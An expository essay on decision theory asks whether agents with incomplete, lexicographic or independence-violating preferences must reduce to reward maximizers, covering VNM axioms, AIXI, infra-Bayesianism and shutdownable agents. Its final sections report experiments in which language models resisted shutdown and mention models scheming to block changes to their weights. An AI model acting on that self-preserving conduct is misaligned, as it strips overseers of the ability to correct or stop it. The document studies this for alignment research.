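# Agents with incomplete, lexicographic or other non-expected-utility preferences, and whether they must reduce to reward maximization

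## What does reward maximization assume about preferences?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns how to act from a numerical signal, the reward, that it receives as it acts. In the standard theory, the agent's only purpose is to maximize the expected sum of its rewards. This assumes that any two courses of action can be compared by their expected sums, so either one is worth more than the other or they tie.

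Not all preferences fit such an order. A person may be unable to rank a career in medicine against a career in music, or may refuse to trade any amount of money against a friend's safety. Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants, have described many such cases. Some researchers now propose building artificial agents with preferences of this kind, usually so that the agents won't resist being shut down. For example, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length (POST), where a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions an agent goes through until it is shut down. Researchers disagree about whether such agents really differ from reward maximizers or eventually turn into them. Following this dispute requires knowing exactly what reward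 maximization assumes about preferences, which has been established by theorems.

### The reward maximizer

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each transition from one state to the next. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Many versions also multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, so they count for less.

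A warehouse robot has to carry a box to a shelf. It gets a reward of −1 for each step and 10 for a delivery. The long aisle takes three steps and never fails, for a total of 7. The short aisle takes one step, but with probability 0.1 the robot jams there and the episode ends without a delivery. The short aisle therefore yields 9 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, an average of 8, so the robot takes it. If the chance of a jam were 0.2, the two aisles would tie, and if it were 0.3, the short aisle would average 6 and the robot would take the long one.

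When the robot chooses an aisle, it chooses a lottery, which is a probability distribution over outcomes or trajectories. Its rewards determine a ranking of every possible lottery over these trajectories, including many it will never face. The converse question is whether, given an agent's ranking of lotteries, some reward function produces it. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, conjectured that one always does. His reward hypothesis is that every goal can be well thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a received numerical signal.

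### Four axioms and a utility function

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had answered half of the question in the 1940s, in their book on the theory of games. Write A ≽ B when the agent finds A at least as good as B, A ≻ B when it strictly prefers A, and A ~ B when it is indifferent. The expression pA + (1 − p)C stands for the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) axioms are four conditions on the agent's ranking of lotteries:

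- Completeness: for any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. A robot that finds neither aisle at least as good as the other violates it.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. A robot violates it by preferring the short aisle to the long one, the long one to waiting, and waiting to the short one.
- Independence: A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every p strictly between 0 and 1. A violator prefers A to B, but changes its mind once a coin toss may replace either of them with C.
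- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then some probability p makes pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. A robot violates it if no chance of injuring a worker, however small, is worth a faster delivery.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives the usual argument for independence. Suppose an agent chooses between A and B after a coin has landed but before anyone has looked at it. If the coin landed heads, the agent gets C whatever it chose. Its choice matters only if the coin landed tails, and then it is a choice between A and B.

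Ordinary engineering goals can violate the independence axiom, even though the argument for it is persuasive. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows this for constrained objectives, where the agent maximizes one quantity while keeping the expected value of another within a limit. Suppose a robot must make as many deliveries as it can while breaking, on average, at most one item a day. Plan A brings 5 deliveries and no breakages. Plan B brings 8 deliveries but 2 breakages, which is over the limit, so the robot prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot carries out its plan or stands idle all day. Plan A then averages 2.5 deliveries, while plan B averages 4 deliveries and one breakage. Plan B is now within the limit, so the robot prefers B. The robot also violates continuity, because if a plan is exactly at the limit, even the slightest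 chance of more breakages puts it over.

The VNM theorem states that an agent's ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents it, where the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. The proof builds u from the probabilities at which the agent is indifferent between options. For example, we can assign utility 1 to the robot's best outcome, a delivery by the short aisle, and utility 0 to its worst, the jam. The robot is indifferent between the long aisle and a short aisle that works with probability 0.8, so a delivery by the long aisle has utility 0.8. Any two numbers could replace 1 and 0 as long as the best outcome gets the higher one, so u is unique only up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, conclude that a value such as 4.3 means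 nothing by itself, and that two utility functions have the same meaning when they produce the same ranking. The theorem does not establish whether an agent ought to satisfy the axioms.

### From utility to reward

The VNM theorem treats each trajectory as a single indivisible outcome, whereas rewards arrive step by step. Utility can still be split into rewards by defining the reward for a transition as the increase in utility it brings, given everything that came before. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole trajectory, so the reward hypothesis is trivially true under the four axioms alone. But such a reward depends on the agent's entire past, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Reinforcement learning algorithms generally use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition.

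Bowling and colleagues worked out what else a Markov reward requires. Their agent exchanges actions and observations with an environment, and has preferences between lotteries over finite histories of that exchange. They assume the agent prefers one policy to another if, from some number of steps onward, it always prefers the histories that the first policy produces. Abel and Ho call this one natural reading among several, and the result depends on it.

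The fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference, concerns what happens when the same transition t comes before two different continuations A and B. Write t·A for "t, then A". Roughly, putting t in front must shrink the agent's preference between A and B by a fixed factor γ(t), somewhere between 0 and 1, whatever A and B are. A ranking has no sizes in it, so "shrink by a factor" needs a translation into lotteries:

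p(t·A) + (1 − p)B ~ p(t·B) + (1 − p)A, where p = 1/(1 + γ(t)).

When γ(t) = 1, the probability p is one half. The agent faces a coin toss between two histories, perhaps a very good one and a dull one, and must go through t at the start of one of them. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent about which one it delays.

The step from here to rewards is short. Let B be the empty history, give that history utility 0, and write r(t) for the utility of t alone. By the VNM theorem the indifference becomes an equation between averages, and rearranging it gives, for any history h,

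u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h).

This is a discounted sum of Markov rewards. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, so a ranking can be represented by such a sum if and only if it satisfies all five axioms. The discount may differ between transitions. The agent's preferences determine the discount, and they determine the rewards up to scale.

No Markov reward can capture the preferences of an inspection robot that has two doors to check and wants to check a different one the second time. After door 1 it prefers door 2, and after door 2 it prefers door 1. Under a Markov reward, discounting can shrink a preference but never reverse it. Since the robot prefers door 2 after door 1, it would also have to prefer door 2 when nothing came before. After door 2, it would then either prefer door 2 again or be indifferent, but it actually prefers door 1. Abel and co-workers used a similar case in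 2021 to prove that Markov rewards cannot express every division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The problem is easy to fix here by adding to the state a record of which door the robot has checked.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had reached a similar result a year earlier from a different axiom, memorylessness. It says that the past doesn't affect how the agent compares futures, so the agent ranks t·L above t·M exactly when it ranks L above M. Added to the VNM axioms, this yields u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)·u(h), where the multiplier m(t) can be any positive number, even one above 1. To get the undiscounted sum that the warehouse robot maximizes, they need a stronger condition, additivity, which requires every multiplier to equal 1.

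The difference matters in practice. Say that a courier, taking each leg of a trip by itself, prefers first leg F′ to F and second leg S′ to S. Let F′ have reward 2 and multiplier 0.1, let F have reward 1 and multiplier 1, and let S′ and S be worth 10 and 8. Then F′ followed by S′ is worth 2 + 1 = 3, while F followed by S is worth 1 + 8 = 9. The courier is memoryless, and still two better legs make a worse trip. Additivity excludes this. Bowling and colleagues show that their axiom covers both cases. If γ(t) may be any positive number it is equivalent to memorylessness, and if γ(t) is always 1 it is equivalent to additivity. (A discount of exactly 0, which they allow so as to mark the end of an episode, breaks memorylessness, since the agent then no longer cares about a future that it would otherwise rank.)

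All these results are about rankings. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that the reward hypothesis holds trivially if the goal is instead just to produce one particular deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. The reward function can give +1 whenever the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes, and −1 otherwise. So the fact that some reward function would have led to the same behavior is very weak evidence about what an agent prefers.

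### Indifference and preferential gaps

Completeness looks more harmless than it is because it allows an agent to be indifferent between two options. But an agent can also lack a preference without regarding the options as equally good, and completeness rules this out.

Suppose someone is choosing between a week in the mountains (X), a week by the sea (Y), and the same week by the sea with breakfast included (Y+). She prefers Y+ to Y and has no preference between X and Y. If she were indifferent between X and Y, she would prefer Y+ to X, because Y+ is better than Y and Y would be as good as X. But she may also have no preference between X and Y+. In that case she has a preferential gap between X and Y, a lack of preference that, unlike indifference, persists when one of the options is made slightly better or worse. An agent's preferences are incomplete if they contain a preferential gap.

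No single utility function can represent her preferences. If equal numbers stand for a lack of preference, then u(X) = u(Y) and u(X) = u(Y+), so u(Y) = u(Y+). But she prefers Y+ to Y, so u(Y+) must be larger than u(Y). Choosing different numbers doesn't help, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal, and her preferences require a third possibility.

*Economics without Preferences* defines indifference without mentioning small improvements. Two options are indifferent when exactly the same things are better than each and exactly the same things are worse. X and Y fail this test because Y+ is better than Y but not better than X. Swapping indifferent options can never turn a harmless series of swaps into a harmful one, but swapping across a gap can. Our holidaymaker might trade Y+ for X and then X for Y, without acting against any preference, and end up with no breakfast.

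According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), Leonard Savage, who extended expected utility to subjective probabilities, discussed how hard it is to tell indifference from incompleteness and chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to". That relation is complete by definition, because nobody strictly prefers each of two things to the other, but it can fail to be transitive when preferences have a gap. Our holidaymaker does not prefer Y+ to X, and she does not prefer X to Y. Transitivity would then require that she not prefer Y+ to Y, but she does.

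### A set of utilities in place of one

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who founded expected utility theory, had doubts about the completeness axiom. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) quotes them calling it "very dubious" whether it is appropriate to idealize reality by assuming completeness. It also quotes Robert Aumann, who gave the first systematic treatment of expected utility without the axiom in 1962 and thought the axiom "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

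A set of utility functions replaces the single one. The agent finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B if and only if every function in the set gives A at least as high an expected utility as B. It strictly prefers A if, in addition, at least one function gives A a strictly higher expected utility. If some functions favor A and others favor B, the agent does not rank the two. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) describes this as unanimity within a family of complete preferences.

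Two functions are enough for the holiday. Let the first measure rest and the second measure company.

| Option | Rest | Company |
|---|---|---|
| X (mountains) | 9 | 2 |
| Y (sea) | 4 | 6 |
| Y+ (sea with breakfast) | 5 | 7 |

Of the two seaside weeks, Y+ is better than Y for both rest and company. X is better than either for rest but worse for company, so there is a preferential gap between X and each of them.

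Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved the general result that a reflexive and transitive ranking of lotteries over a finite set of outcomes has such a representation exactly when it satisfies independence and continuity. The same holds for well-behaved infinite sets of outcomes (compact metric spaces). An agent that drops only completeness therefore still compares lotteries by expected utility, but with a set of utility functions instead of a single one. The set is unique in roughly the same sense as a single utility function, except that one can also add weighted sums of its members. Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, later showed that the set can be chosen so that whenever the agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, every function in the set gives the preferred lottery a strictly higher expected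 utility.

Aumann instead looked for one utility function that agrees with all the agent's preferences. Adding up rest and company gives such a function, with scores of 12 for Y+, 11 for X and 10 for Y, so Y+ ranks above Y, as the agent prefers. Maximizing this sum never selects an option when the agent prefers another available one. But the sum also ranks Y+ above X and X above Y, although the agent has no preference between the options in either pair. Giving rest three times the weight of company would put X at the top. Manolo (2002), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, a draft that shares its title with the published article, points out that nobody can recover the agent's preferences from a function of Aumann's type, because it adds rankings where the agent has no preference. A reward function can therefore agree with every preference of an agent with incomplete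 preferences and still not rank options as the agent does.

Unanimity has an odd consequence for lotteries. Suppose we add a city break Z that scores 6 on rest and 3 on company. The agent has a gap between X and Z, and another between Y and Z. A coin toss between X and Y averages 6.5 on rest and 4 on company, so the agent prefers the toss to Z although it prefers neither X nor Y to Z. This violates Negative Dominance, the plausible principle that one lottery can be better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) discusses the conflict between this principle, incompleteness and independence. Someone who wants to allow gaps will probably have to accept the violation or weaken independence too.

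### Giving up continuity or independence

Agents with lexicographic preferences rank options by a first goal and use a second goal only to break ties. They too need more than one utility function, but they apply the functions in order instead of giving each one a veto, so their preferences are complete. Their preferences are also transitive and satisfy independence, but they violate continuity, as with the robot that will accept no risk of injury for the sake of speed. A set of ordinary utility functions under the unanimity rule cannot represent such preferences. McCarthy and colleagues show that any ranking represented by such a set must satisfy a continuity condition, and even a weaker condition of Aumann's excludes lexicographic order.

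Independence fails whenever the value of a lottery is something other than the average of the values of its outcomes. For example, a cautious designer might score lotteries by their mean return minus its variance. The resulting agent prefers a sure 1 to a sure 0. But if a fair coin flip may replace either prize with −10, the gamble with the 1 scores −4.5 − 30.25 = −34.75 and the gamble with the 0 scores −5 − 25 = −30, so the agent now prefers the gamble with the 0. Bowling and colleagues treat an example with a variance penalty as a violation of their fifth axiom, which a richer state can repair. A richer state allows a reward function to produce the same best policy in their example, but it cannot recover the agent's full ranking of lotteries, because a lottery's variance is not an average of values assigned to its outcomes, however much history the state includes.

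Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, points out that mainstream reinforcement learning also violates independence. Many algorithms give the agent a bonus for keeping its choices random, in proportion to the entropy of its policy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices. With a bonus of weight 1, an agent that picks at random between two actions worth 7 each would value its position at about 7.69, whereas independence implies that a lottery over two things worth 7 is worth 7. Pitis argues that independence should apply only to chance, the randomness that the environment imposes, and not to the agent's own choice, where having options may be valuable in itself. Two further conditions on choice then single out the standard randomizing policy and its bonus, though Pitis concedes that the result depends heavily on part of one condition, which is a strong assumption.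 On this view, the agent still has a reward function for everything the environment does to it.

| Departure | Axiom it drops | Typical behavior | What replaces the single utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete preferences | Completeness | Has no preference between X and Y, and a small improvement to Y does not change that | A set of utility functions that must all agree |
| Lexicographic preferences | Continuity | Accepts no loss on the first goal for any gain on the second | An ordered list of utility functions |
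| Independence-violating preferences | Independence | Reverses a preference when the same third option is mixed into both lotteries | A function of the whole lottery, such as mean minus variance |

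## Why might a theory of agency have to reduce to reward maximization?

Physicists expect a new theory to agree with the old one wherever the old one worked, which they call the correspondence principle. For a train or a cannonball, special relativity gives almost the same answers as Newton's mechanics, and the difference vanishes as speeds become small compared with the speed of light. The same principle suggests why a theory of agents that violate the expected utility axioms might still reduce to reward maximization. Expected utility theory seems to describe ideal agents well, so any better theory of agents should agree with it about them.

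### The correspondence argument

The argument appears in a discussion under *We are confused about agency*, a forum post about agent foundations, the field that looks for a mathematical account of what agents are and how they should reason. People in the field often say that everyone is confused about agency. The post's author is about 65% confident that this is the wrong description, and compares agency to biological life, which has some common principles but many different mechanisms.

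One commenter replied that the claim is really about the current paradigm. The commenter argued that the anomalies and limitations of expected utility maximization suggest that a much better theory can be found, as similar problems did in physics before Einstein. The author answered that expected utility works quite well for ideal agents, and that there is no reason in advance to expect an elegant theory of bounded agents, which have limited computing power and memory.

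The correspondence argument came in response to this. Its proponent argued that physics is not special, and that a comprehensive theory of agents with some bound b "should recover a theory of non-bounded agency in the limit" and is probably incorrect if it doesn't. The author replied that this constrains a clean theory of bounded agents if there is one, but doesn't show that there is one. The proponent had not meant the argument as a proof, and attributed the disagreement to different priors. A further comment in the thread takes a middle position, that a theory of bounded agents might be like a laptop's operating system. The system can't avoid complicated code for the keyboard, the screen and the wifi, but people can still understand it because its designers built it in layers on good principles.

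The author's reply is correct, but it makes a second concession by granting only that a clean theory should approach *some* theory of unbounded agency. Getting from there to reward maximization also requires assuming that expected utility maximization is the right theory of unbounded agents. The author more or less accepts this assumption, but it doesn't follow from the correspondence principle.

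Lifting the bound on an agent's computing power would let it foresee more consequences and estimate their probabilities better. This would close the preferential gaps that come from haste or ignorance. But the holidaymaker who has no preference between the mountains and the sea may already know everything about both weeks, so her preferences could stay incomplete however much computing power she had.

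A weaker version of the argument survives this objection. A theory of agency should agree with expected utility theory about agents whose preferences satisfy the VNM axioms, but this doesn't require every agent to satisfy them. Similarly, the van der Waals equation for real gases reduces to the ideal gas law when its two correction constants are zero, but those constants aren't zero for carbon dioxide.

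### AIXI

The usual candidate for the unbounded agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say it was originally meant to be a nearly parameter-free "formal gold standard" for artificial general intelligence. *AIXI Agent foundations*, a series of forum posts, proposes the theory of AIXI as a central paradigm for the field.

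AIXI exchanges actions and percepts with an environment that it does not know. Each percept consists of an observation and a reward. AIXI considers, roughly, every environment that a computer program could simulate, and gives each environment ν a starting weight w(ν) that is larger for shorter programs. A common choice is 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits. Its overall prediction is the weighted sum

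ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w(ν) · ν(percepts | actions).

As percepts arrive, environments that predicted them badly lose weight. The true environment ν is one term of the sum, so ξ always gives the actual percepts at least w(ν) times the probability that ν gives them. This puts a fixed limit on how far AIXI's predictions can fall behind those of someone who knew ν from the start.

AIXI chooses each action by planning to the end of its horizon. For each possible action, it averages over the percepts that might follow, assumes it will then choose the best next action, averages again, and so on. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

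For example, suppose a machine has two levers. The left one has given a reward of 1 on every pull so far, and AIXI has never tried the right one. Only two programs still fit the evidence. In the 10-bit program the right lever gives nothing, and in the 12-bit program it gives 3 every time. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. With one pull left, the right lever is worth 0.6 on average, so AIXI pulls the left one. With three pulls left, always pulling left yields 3. Trying the right lever first yields 9 if the 12-bit program is correct and 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 if the 10-bit program is, for an average of 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4. AIXI therefore tries the right lever, without needing a separate rule about when to explore.

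People treat AIXI as the ideal because it starts with every computable hypothesis, has unlimited time to calculate, and uses all its evidence. But its percepts include a reward from the start. Removing an agent's limits improves its beliefs and plans but doesn't change the goal its designer gave it. AIXI therefore shows what a reward maximizer without these limits would do, but it is no evidence that every agent without them must maximize reward.

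AIXI also has a well-known defect as a model of real agents, which are part of the world they reason about. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls AIXI dualistic, because it exists outside its environment, like a person playing a video game, and has to be larger than the environment. AIXI can't represent a world that contains itself, because it is harder to compute than any environment among its hypotheses.

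Researchers have tried to repair this without changing the goal. Reflective AIXI adds environments that can consult a "reflective" oracle, which puts the agent at the same level of incomputability as its hypotheses. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and plans only one step ahead. Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI, which uses one universal distribution to predict both its actions and its percepts. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI fails to learn an environment that returns each action as the next percept. An adversary has to pick those actions, and the agent might never choose them itself. Rescaling the distribution so that its probabilities add up to 1 removes the problem in deterministic environments.

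All three variants still choose actions for their expected reward. Reflective AIXI comes closest to what the correspondence argument requires, because some version of it can be approximated by an algorithm that can be stopped at any time and gets closer to the ideal the longer it runs. The running time then serves as the bound b. But Wyeth and Hutter consider it a serious limitation that reflective AIXI models an agent with unlimited computation. It is not a theory of how an agent with a fixed computational budget ought to reason.

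### Three meanings of "reduce"

People who say that an agent "reduces" to a reward maximizer may be making any of three claims, which need separate evidence: that one reward function describes the agent, that its choices increasingly resemble a reward maximizer's, or that something will turn it into one.

Reduction by representation means that the expected sum of a single reward function ranks all options as the agent does. Once we know the agent's preferences, we can prove that such a function exists by constructing it, or disprove it by finding preferences that no reward function could produce, such as a preferential gap.

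Behavior alone can't settle the question, because a function that rewards whatever the agent does will fit any policy. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, another forum post, also points this out. Such a function contains only the agent's choices. If the holidaymaker picks the mountains from a list of all three holidays, the function rewards that choice and neither seaside week, so it omits her preference for the seaside week with breakfast over the one without.

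Reduction in a limit means that the agent's choices approach those of a reward maximizer as a named parameter approaches a stated value. A proof can establish this, and measurements at several values of the parameter can support it. The phrase "as agents become more intelligent" doesn't name a parameter, because it doesn't specify what would be measured and what would stay fixed. The distance from the limit also matters, because an agent that would maximize reward with infinite computing power may behave quite differently with the computing power it has.

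Reduction under pressure is the causal claim that exploitation, bargaining, self-modification or further training turns an agent into a reward maximizer. In the classic version, an agent with gaps in its preferences should fill them because others could otherwise exploit it for a sure loss. Testing such a claim requires either exposing agents to the pressure and comparing their preferences before and after, or proving that no agent of the original kind could withstand it.

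*Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* offers two possible explanations for why language models sometimes scheme to prevent changes to their weights, much as single-minded maximizers do in fiction. One is that almost any mind comes to act this way once it is smart enough. The other is that the models imitate what people have written about AI, in which case they might act differently if people had made different predictions.

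Researchers could separate the two explanations by training models of increasing ability on text with and without such predictions. If scheming rose with ability in both groups, imitation of these predictions would be a poor explanation. Even then, resistance to change wouldn't be a sign that the gaps in a model's preferences had closed, because an agent with incomplete preferences may also want to keep the preferences it has.

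### The worst case over a set of probabilities

Several theories meet the weaker demand of the correspondence argument, because they contain expected utility as a special case. An agent with a set of utility functions that must all agree becomes an expected utility maximizer when the set has one member. The same is true of an agent with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

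This is the starting point of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed. It addresses the fact that an agent smaller than its environment can't have an exact and complete hypothesis about it. The agent may know some regularities and have no idea about the rest. A set of distributions can express this, by including every distribution that fits the regularities. The agent then judges each action by its lowest expected value over the set, and chooses the action for which this value is highest:

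choose the action a that maximizes min E_P[u | a], where the minimum runs over all distributions P in the set.

For the warehouse robot, the short aisle is worth 9 without a jam and −1 with one, and the long aisle is always worth 7. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the short aisle jams with probability 0.1 or 0.3, and has no probabilities for these two cases.

| Option | If jams have probability 0.1 | If jams have probability 0.3 | Worst case |
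|---|---|---|---|
| Short aisle | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Long aisle | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The robot takes the long aisle. If we remove 0.3 from the set, the minimum is over a single probability, and the robot takes the short aisle for its expected value of 8, like any reward maximizer. We can also move the second probability gradually toward the first. If it is 0.1 + d, the short aisle has a worst case of 8 − 10d, and the robot takes it once d is below 0.1. The robot's rule therefore reduces to reward maximization as d approaches zero, though in this choice the robot acts like a reward maximizer well before that limit.

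The robot with two distributions is nevertheless not a reward maximizer. Suppose there is also a ramp, which is worth 6 if the short aisle is worth 8, and 8 if the short aisle is worth 6. Both have a worst case of 6, so the robot is indifferent between them. But if the robot tosses a fair coin to choose, its expected value is 7 in either case, so it strictly prefers tossing the coin. This violates independence, which requires a coin toss between two equally good options to be as good as either. No reward function gives the three options expected sums that match the robot's ranking.

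One can also apply the unanimity rule to the two distributions, so that the robot prefers an aisle only if it is at least as good under both and better under at least one. The robot then has no preference between the short aisle and the long one. It would still have none if the short aisle were worth 0.5 more under each distribution, so this is a preferential gap rather than indifference. The worst-case rule avoids the gap but violates independence. The robot's uncertainty is the same under both rules, so an agent's beliefs alone do not determine which axiom it violates.

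Learning may shrink the set of distributions. If the robot makes a thousand trips and the short aisle jams on about a tenth of them, it has good reason to drop the distribution that puts the probability of a jam at 0.3. But this holds only if the jams follow a stable probability. If they depend on things the robot can't model, such as what the human workers decide to leave in the aisle, the robot may have good reason to keep a set of distributions however long it works there.

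Imprecise probabilities fit naturally into AIXI, because the probabilities that its hypotheses assign to the next percept may add up to less than 1. This happens because a program may stop producing percepts. Suppose that after some action, a reward of 10 has probability 0.6, a reward of 2 has probability 0.3, and the remaining 0.1 is missing. If the missing probability means that everything ends and no reward comes, the action is worth 6.6. It could also mean that AIXI doesn't know what will happen. Its beliefs are then the set of all distributions that add the missing 0.1 somewhere, and the worst of these adds it to the lowest possible reward. If that reward is −5, the action's worst-case value is 6.1. If it is 0, the value is 6.6, the same as under the first interpretation. When no probability is missing, the set contains only one distribution, and AIXI computes an ordinary expected value.

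### Rewards the agent never sees

A theory can also keep expected utility and drop the assumption that the agent observes its reward. Suppose Alice, who lives in Dominica, donates to a charity that prevents malaria in Africa. She cares whether her money saves someone, but she will probably never find out. Vanessa Kosoy's essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* develops a theory for agents like her, whose rewards depend on the state of the world whether or not they can observe it. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which every observation includes the reward.

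Conversely, the agent can replace each reward it can't see with that reward's expected value, given what it has observed and what it believed at the start. This conversion leaves every policy's expected utility unchanged, so agents with imperceptible rewards do reduce to ordinary reward maximizers in the sense of representation. But it changes how much the agent seems to have left to learn.

For example, suppose that one of two levers saves a life whenever Alice pulls it, the other does nothing, and she can never observe which is which. She thinks both possibilities equally likely, so each pull has an expected value of half a life whichever lever she chooses, and the conversion makes this her reward. Learning theorists measure an agent by its regret, the amount by which it falls short of someone who knew the environment from the start. In the original problem, that person would save a life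 with every pull, so Alice's regret is half a life per pull. After the conversion, even the informed person receives only half a life per pull, so Alice's regret is zero although she has learned nothing. Kosoy adds that the conversion makes the reward function more complex, so a general learning algorithm may need much more computation.

No agent could learn to do well in this example, since no experiment gives evidence about which lever is the right one. The essay therefore restricts rewards to features of the world that make some observable difference. It proves that for each such reward function there is an experiment whose expected result equals the reward that was due when the experiment began. Running the experiment may itself lower the reward. For example, a machine might bend scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box, where opening the shutter to look makes the machine's arms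 thrash and ruin the paperclips. The agent has to look sometimes to learn, and otherwise leave the shutter closed. The essay also proves a limit on the regret of such an agent, assuming that its experiments end within a bounded expected time.

This theory departs from reward maximization much less than the worst-case rule does. It relies on the VNM theorem, since it values a mixture of states at the average of their values. Kosoy also considers rewards that depend on both the state of the world and the agent's past observations. Such rewards can make any policy optimal, whatever the agent believed at the start. This is again the problem with inferring preferences from behavior, and the remedy here is to let the reward depend only on the state of the world.

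### An unbounded agent that imitates

So far, the ideal agent with unlimited computing power has been AIXI or something close to it. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, proposes a different one. He points out that people learn much of what they can do from others, often without any explicit reward, as when a child learns to apologize or a driver learns to merge into traffic. His ideal agent learns in the same way.

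Like AIXI, Ortega's agent starts with a weighted mixture of computer programs that favors short ones. But AIXI's programs predict only percepts, while each of Ortega's programs generates the whole history, including the actions. The agent draws its next action at random, according to the mixture's probabilities for what comes next in the history, rather than searching for the action with the highest value.

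The agent must not treat its own actions as evidence. Suppose two programs agree about how the world responds to every action, but one predicts that the agent will go left and the other predicts that it will go right. If the agent goes left and counts this as evidence, it will become more confident in the first program, although it has learned nothing about the world. Ortega's agent therefore changes the weights of its programs only when the world responds.

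An action is correct here if it is the one the world would have supplied had the agent not had to act. Suppose the agent reads a long list of questions, and a random draw decides whether the world or the agent supplies each answer. The agent doesn't know in advance when it will have to answer, so it must be ready every time, and the answers it sees are evidence about the ones it has to give.

Ortega proves that the total expected divergence between the agent's answers and the world's is finite. If the draw gives each answer to the agent with probability ρ, and w is the starting weight of the program that describes the world, the total is at most

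ρ/(1 − ρ) · (−ln w).

When each question has only one correct answer, the same limit applies to the expected number of mistakes. For example, with a fair coin and a weight of 2⁻²⁰, the agent makes at most about 14 mistakes on average over infinitely many questions. If it has to give three out of every four answers, the limit rises to about 42, because it sees fewer of the world's answers for each one it gives.

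An agent can learn by imitating answers to questions, and those answers can come from any rule that a computer can follow. If the questions describe finite-horizon decision problems with rewards, and the answers are what an optimal planner would do, the agent learns to act as a reward maximizer on such problems. Other rules may put a safety constraint before a second objective, or follow a list of norms. Ortega shows that one agent can learn many such rules and when to apply each, so that reward is one kind of observation among many. Reward maximization, usually treated as the general case, then becomes a special case of imitation.

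The guarantee fails if the draw depends on what the answer would have been, as when the world supplies only the easy answers. It can also fail if the agent can tell beforehand which answers it will have to give, because what it learned from the others may not carry over to those. The result limits how far the agent's actions can differ from the world's. Ortega doesn't claim that the agent earns the most reward or that it is safe, and if the world provides bad examples, the agent will learn to follow them.

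By the standard of reward, the agent also makes avoidable mistakes while it learns. If it assigns probability 0.7 to one answer and 0.3 to another, it chooses between them with those probabilities and is right with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A reward maximizer that earned 1 for each correct answer would always give the likelier one and be right with probability 0.7. Someone who thinks an ideal agent should make the best use of what it knows will count this against Ortega's proposal. But this reason to prefer maximization as the ideal doesn't come from the correspondence principle.

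The two ideals agree over a wide range of problems. When the world's examples come from a computable reward maximizer, Ortega's agent departs substantially from them only finitely many times, so it recovers the old theory on problems where a computer can apply it. His theorem doesn't extend to AIXI itself, because AIXI's policy isn't computable.

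## How does an agent with no preference about its own lifespan choose?

POST is a proposed solution to the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently (Thornley, 2024, *The shutdown problem*). Simple agents like MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, don't raise the problem because they don't know that people can turn them off and couldn't stop them. The problem arises with agents that know about the button and can interfere with it, for example by copying themselves to another server. Many different goals give such agents a reason to interfere, because an agent usually achieves more of its goal if it keeps running.

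*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines how far experiments support this worry. In the most thorough one, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading language models a list of math problems, and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of cases. An instruction to comply lowered this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. Thorstad concludes that such results are weak evidence about cases where the request and its reasons are clear, and even weaker evidence about cases where an agent is about to cause a catastrophe.

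The theorems about shutdown address a different question, which is what an agent would have to prefer in order to leave the button alone.

### Why the two payoffs have to match

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) study an agent that acts once, sees whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. The agent maximizes expected utility. Its utility comes from its normal goal if the button is not pressed and from shutting down if it is, and the designer has to decide how much shutting down is worth. They prove that the agent will give something up to make a press less likely if shutdown is worth too little, and to make a press more likely if it is worth too much.

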